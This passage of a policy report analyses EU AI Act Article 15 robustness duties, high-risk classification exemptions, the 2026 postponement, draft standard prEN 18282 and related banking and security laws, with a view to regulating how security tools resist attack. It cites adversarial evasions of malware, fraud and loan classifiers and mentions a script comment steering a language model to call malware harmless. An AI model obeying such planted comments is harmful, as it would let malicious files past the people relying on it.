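The third item covers both evasion and adversarial examples, which NIST's taxonomy also describes. It applies to inputs based on their purpose, not how the attacker made them, so it would cover a phisher's blurred logo as well as an alteration calculated from a gradient.

Article 15 sets no limit on how often an attack may succeed. But under Article 13, the instructions for use must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the maker has tested and that buyers can expect. Buyers need more than an accuracy figure. In the experiments with synthetic speech, the detector with the most errors on the standard test resisted altered speech best when the researchers combined it with Amazon's Voice ID.

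### Which uses count as high-risk

A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, or is such a product itself. Any other system can be high-risk only if its intended use appears in Annex III, an exhaustive list covering eight areas. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret that list with many examples. The draft isn't binding. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026.

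The table applies the Act and the draft guidelines to the uses in question, with two high-risk uses for comparison.

| Use | Does Article 15 apply? |
|---|---|
| Spam filtering, attachment scanning, antivirus | No |
| Intrusion detection at a power or water company | No, if it serves only cybersecurity |
| Fraud scoring of card payments | No |
| Checking a loan applicant's documents for forgery | No, if detecting fraud is the main purpose |
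| Scoring a loan applicant's creditworthiness | Yes |
| Face or voice verification | No |
| Searching footage of a crowd for a wanted person | Yes |

**Biometrics.** Annex III lists remote biometric identification, which compares people with a database without their active involvement. Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces the list, which excludes verification used only to check that somebody "is the person he or she claims to be". The European Commission gives two examples of excluded uses, logging in to a bank account online and calling a bank's customer service, which closely match the cases of face and voice fraud.

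The legislators gave their reasons in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act. Errors in remote identification can lead to discrimination, according to recital 54, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. According to the European Commission's summary of recital 17, verification is likely to have a minor impact on fundamental rights compared with remote identification, because remote identification may process the data of many people who aren't taking part. This reasoning covers the effect on the person in front of the camera but not on the person whose identity an impostor is using.

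The exclusion may also discourage identity services from searching for the same face under other names, a check that would probably have exposed Eric Jaklitsch, who claimed benefits in California with forged driving licences. The draft's examples leave unclear whether such a search would make a system high-risk. A border gate that compares travellers with their passports is exempt, but one that also compares them with a criminal database is not. However, checking visitors against a watchlist at the entrance to an event is exempt if they know about the check and deliberately face the camera. An identity service that added a search for duplicates might have to comply with the high-risk rules.

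**Financial fraud.** Credit scoring is high-risk because it can determine whether somebody gets a loan, housing or electricity, and because it may discriminate. The Act makes an exception for systems "used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". The European Commission says fraud detection must be the system's main purpose, and a typical example is a tool that recognises forged identity documents or income statements. Jaklitsch got past this kind of check, but it was used for benefits rather than credit. Card payment scoring seems to fall outside the high-risk list even without the exception, because it doesn't assess whether somebody can repay a debt.

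The Commission cites recital 58 for the general rule that fraud detection should not be high-risk, but its passage on the exception explains the exception's limits more than its purpose. Presumably the legislators didn't want to burden systems that protect both banks and customers. The exception means that different rules apply to systems open to technically very similar attacks. In the Sony researchers' experiment, changing one field got a loan application past a classifier, and a European lender using such a classifier would have to comply with Article 15. The same researchers evaded a working fraud detection system, but a bank's fraud detector would not have to comply.

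**Cybersecurity.** The high-risk list includes safety components of critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply. Recital 55, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, excludes components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes". A safety component directly protects people, property or the infrastructure itself from physical harm. The European Commission therefore counts a fire alarm controller in a cloud computing centre as high-risk, but not a system that helps detect unauthorised access. The Commission also excludes components designed solely to prevent damage caused by third parties.

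This distinction is hard to defend for industrial networks. An intruder who gets past the detector at a power station may be able to cause the kind of physical harm that a safety component is meant to prevent. One of the two goals in the StealthCup contest was to put a simulated plant into an unsafe state.

Mail and antivirus classifiers mostly fall outside the listed areas. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Article 50* gives spam filters as an example of minimal-risk AI, on which the Act imposes no further requirements.

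Security software built into a regulated product might still have been classified as high-risk through product law. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* describes a Commission document that applied this reasoning to connected devices. A 2026 amendment has since narrowed this route by excluding products that need outside assessment solely because of risks other than those to health and safety.

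The language models used to classify suspicious files may come under a different part of the Act. Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models must carry out adversarial testing to find systemic risks, such as large-scale harm to public safety. They don't have to test whether a comment in a script can make the model classify malware as harmless.

### The postponement

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which also narrowed the product route, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The legislators explained that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, and that keeping the original dates would have raised compliance costs. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first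 old deadline.

Both new dates are fixed. *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a law firm note on Legal 500, warns companies not to expect another extension if the standards are late again.

Many older systems will remain exempt after these dates. Article 15 will apply to a lender's credit model that is on the market before 2 December 2027 only if the model's design changes significantly afterwards. Further copies of the same model are also exempt. The European Parliament and Council set a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, but none for private lenders. The recital on this exemption gives no guidance on whether retraining a model on new data counts as a significant change. If retraining doesn't count, a lender could keep using an old design indefinitely without having to protect it against altered applications.

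### A draft standard

Article 15 leaves the details to technical standards. Once the EU has officially recognised a harmonised standard, a maker who follows it can presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The AI cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, was still a draft when the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC published *Artificial intelligence* (2026) in May. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a page by the German standards body DIN, gives 15 July as the end of the draft's public enquiry. There seems to be no final version as of early December.

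The draft would require makers to meet the general duty by identifying relevant attacks, deciding how much knowledge to assume the attacker has, running tests and comparing the results with acceptance criteria. It has separate sections on poisoning, evasion and red-team tests.

Its definition of an adversarial example requires a small change to an ordinary input. The 13 altered bytes that fooled Magika fit this definition, but the large amount of game text that fooled Cylance's antivirus product does not. The broader term "model evasion" covers any attack that changes a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs, so it would include both.

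CEN and CENELEC state that the measures don't guarantee protection against every attack. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, a maker may use another one and justify the choice in the system's documentation. This flexibility is sensible, given how many published defences have failed, but it makes the quality of the tests very important. A maker who trained a classifier on one kind of alteration and tested it only on the same kind would get a reassuring result that might not hold for other kinds.

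The standard may be published before the experts have dealt with all the comments on it. CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced an exceptional procedure for AI standards that skips the final vote if the enquiry is favourable. The experts then have to leave comments from the enquiry for the next version.

### Banking and security law

Other European laws cover many of the systems that the AI Act leaves out, but they approach the problem differently.

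The rules that accompany the second Payment Services Directive require payment providers to monitor transactions for fraud and regularly test their security measures. Providers with low fraud rates face fewer requirements. For example, a provider may skip the usual second proof of identity for some online card payments of up to €100 if fraud makes up no more than 0.13 percent of the value of its online card payments. For payments of up to €500, the limit is 0.01 percent, or €100 of fraud per €1 million. A fraudulent payment that evades detection raises the fraud rate whether the criminal calculated or guessed that it would pass, so providers have a reason to prevent both, but the rate reveals a weakness only after somebody has lost money.

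Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and other financial companies to test their computer systems. Supervisors select some of these companies for further tests, at least every three years, by specialists who imitate real attackers on live systems. The specialists could try to get altered payments past a fraud classifier, but the law doesn't specifically require this.

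The NIS2 directive requires organisations in sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure to manage cybersecurity risks and have procedures for checking whether their measures work. A power company might therefore have to assess its intrusion detector, but the directive doesn't mention deceptive inputs to a classifier.

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements, including antivirus software and intrusion detectors. Makers must test these products and repair vulnerabilities. A way to evade a classifier may well count as a vulnerability, since the US vulnerability database has an entry for the leak of Proofpoint's spam scores and CERT/CC issued a notice about a bypass of Cylance's product. If a product is also a high-risk AI system, complying with this law can satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, to the extent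 that the maker's declaration of conformity covers it.

None of these four laws explicitly requires a test with manipulated inputs.

### Should the exclusions remain?

The European Commission defends a short list of high-risk uses, arguing that it spares most systems unnecessary burdens. Besides Article 15, high-risk systems face many other requirements, including conformity assessments, technical documentation and human oversight. These could be a serious problem for security products, which have to change quickly. Cylance, for example, corrected its scoring within days of the published attack. If each significant change required new paperwork, customers might wait longer for protection. Making a classifier more robust can also make it less accurate, as Google's tests with Magika showed.

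Companies that lose money to fraud have their own reasons to improve their systems, but that incentive is weaker when somebody else bears the loss. An antivirus maker doesn't pay for a customer's stolen files, and an identity service may not bear the full cost of a false benefit claim. Buyers of these products need to know how well they resist attack, but the makers have little reason to publish poor results. The vendor ID-Pal's *The EU AI Act’s Invisible Clause* points out that matching faces when a customer opens an account isn't automatically high-risk and so doesn't require full compliance.

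Extending Article 15 to identity checks would not have prevented every fraud. Neither the group in Shanghai nor Jaklitsch had to defeat the face comparison, so a test of that step alone would have missed both methods. A useful test would have to cover the whole procedure, from the camera and the document to the final decision.

Legislators could require such a test without imposing the rest of the high-risk rules. Vendors of identity checks and security products would have to commission outsiders to attack their products and publish the results, but could still update their software without a new conformity assessment. The draft standard could be a starting point, since CEN and CENELEC allow its use for systems that aren't high-risk. Bank supervisors might be able to start sooner by asking the specialists who already attack banks' live systems to include the fraud classifier and the voice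 check.
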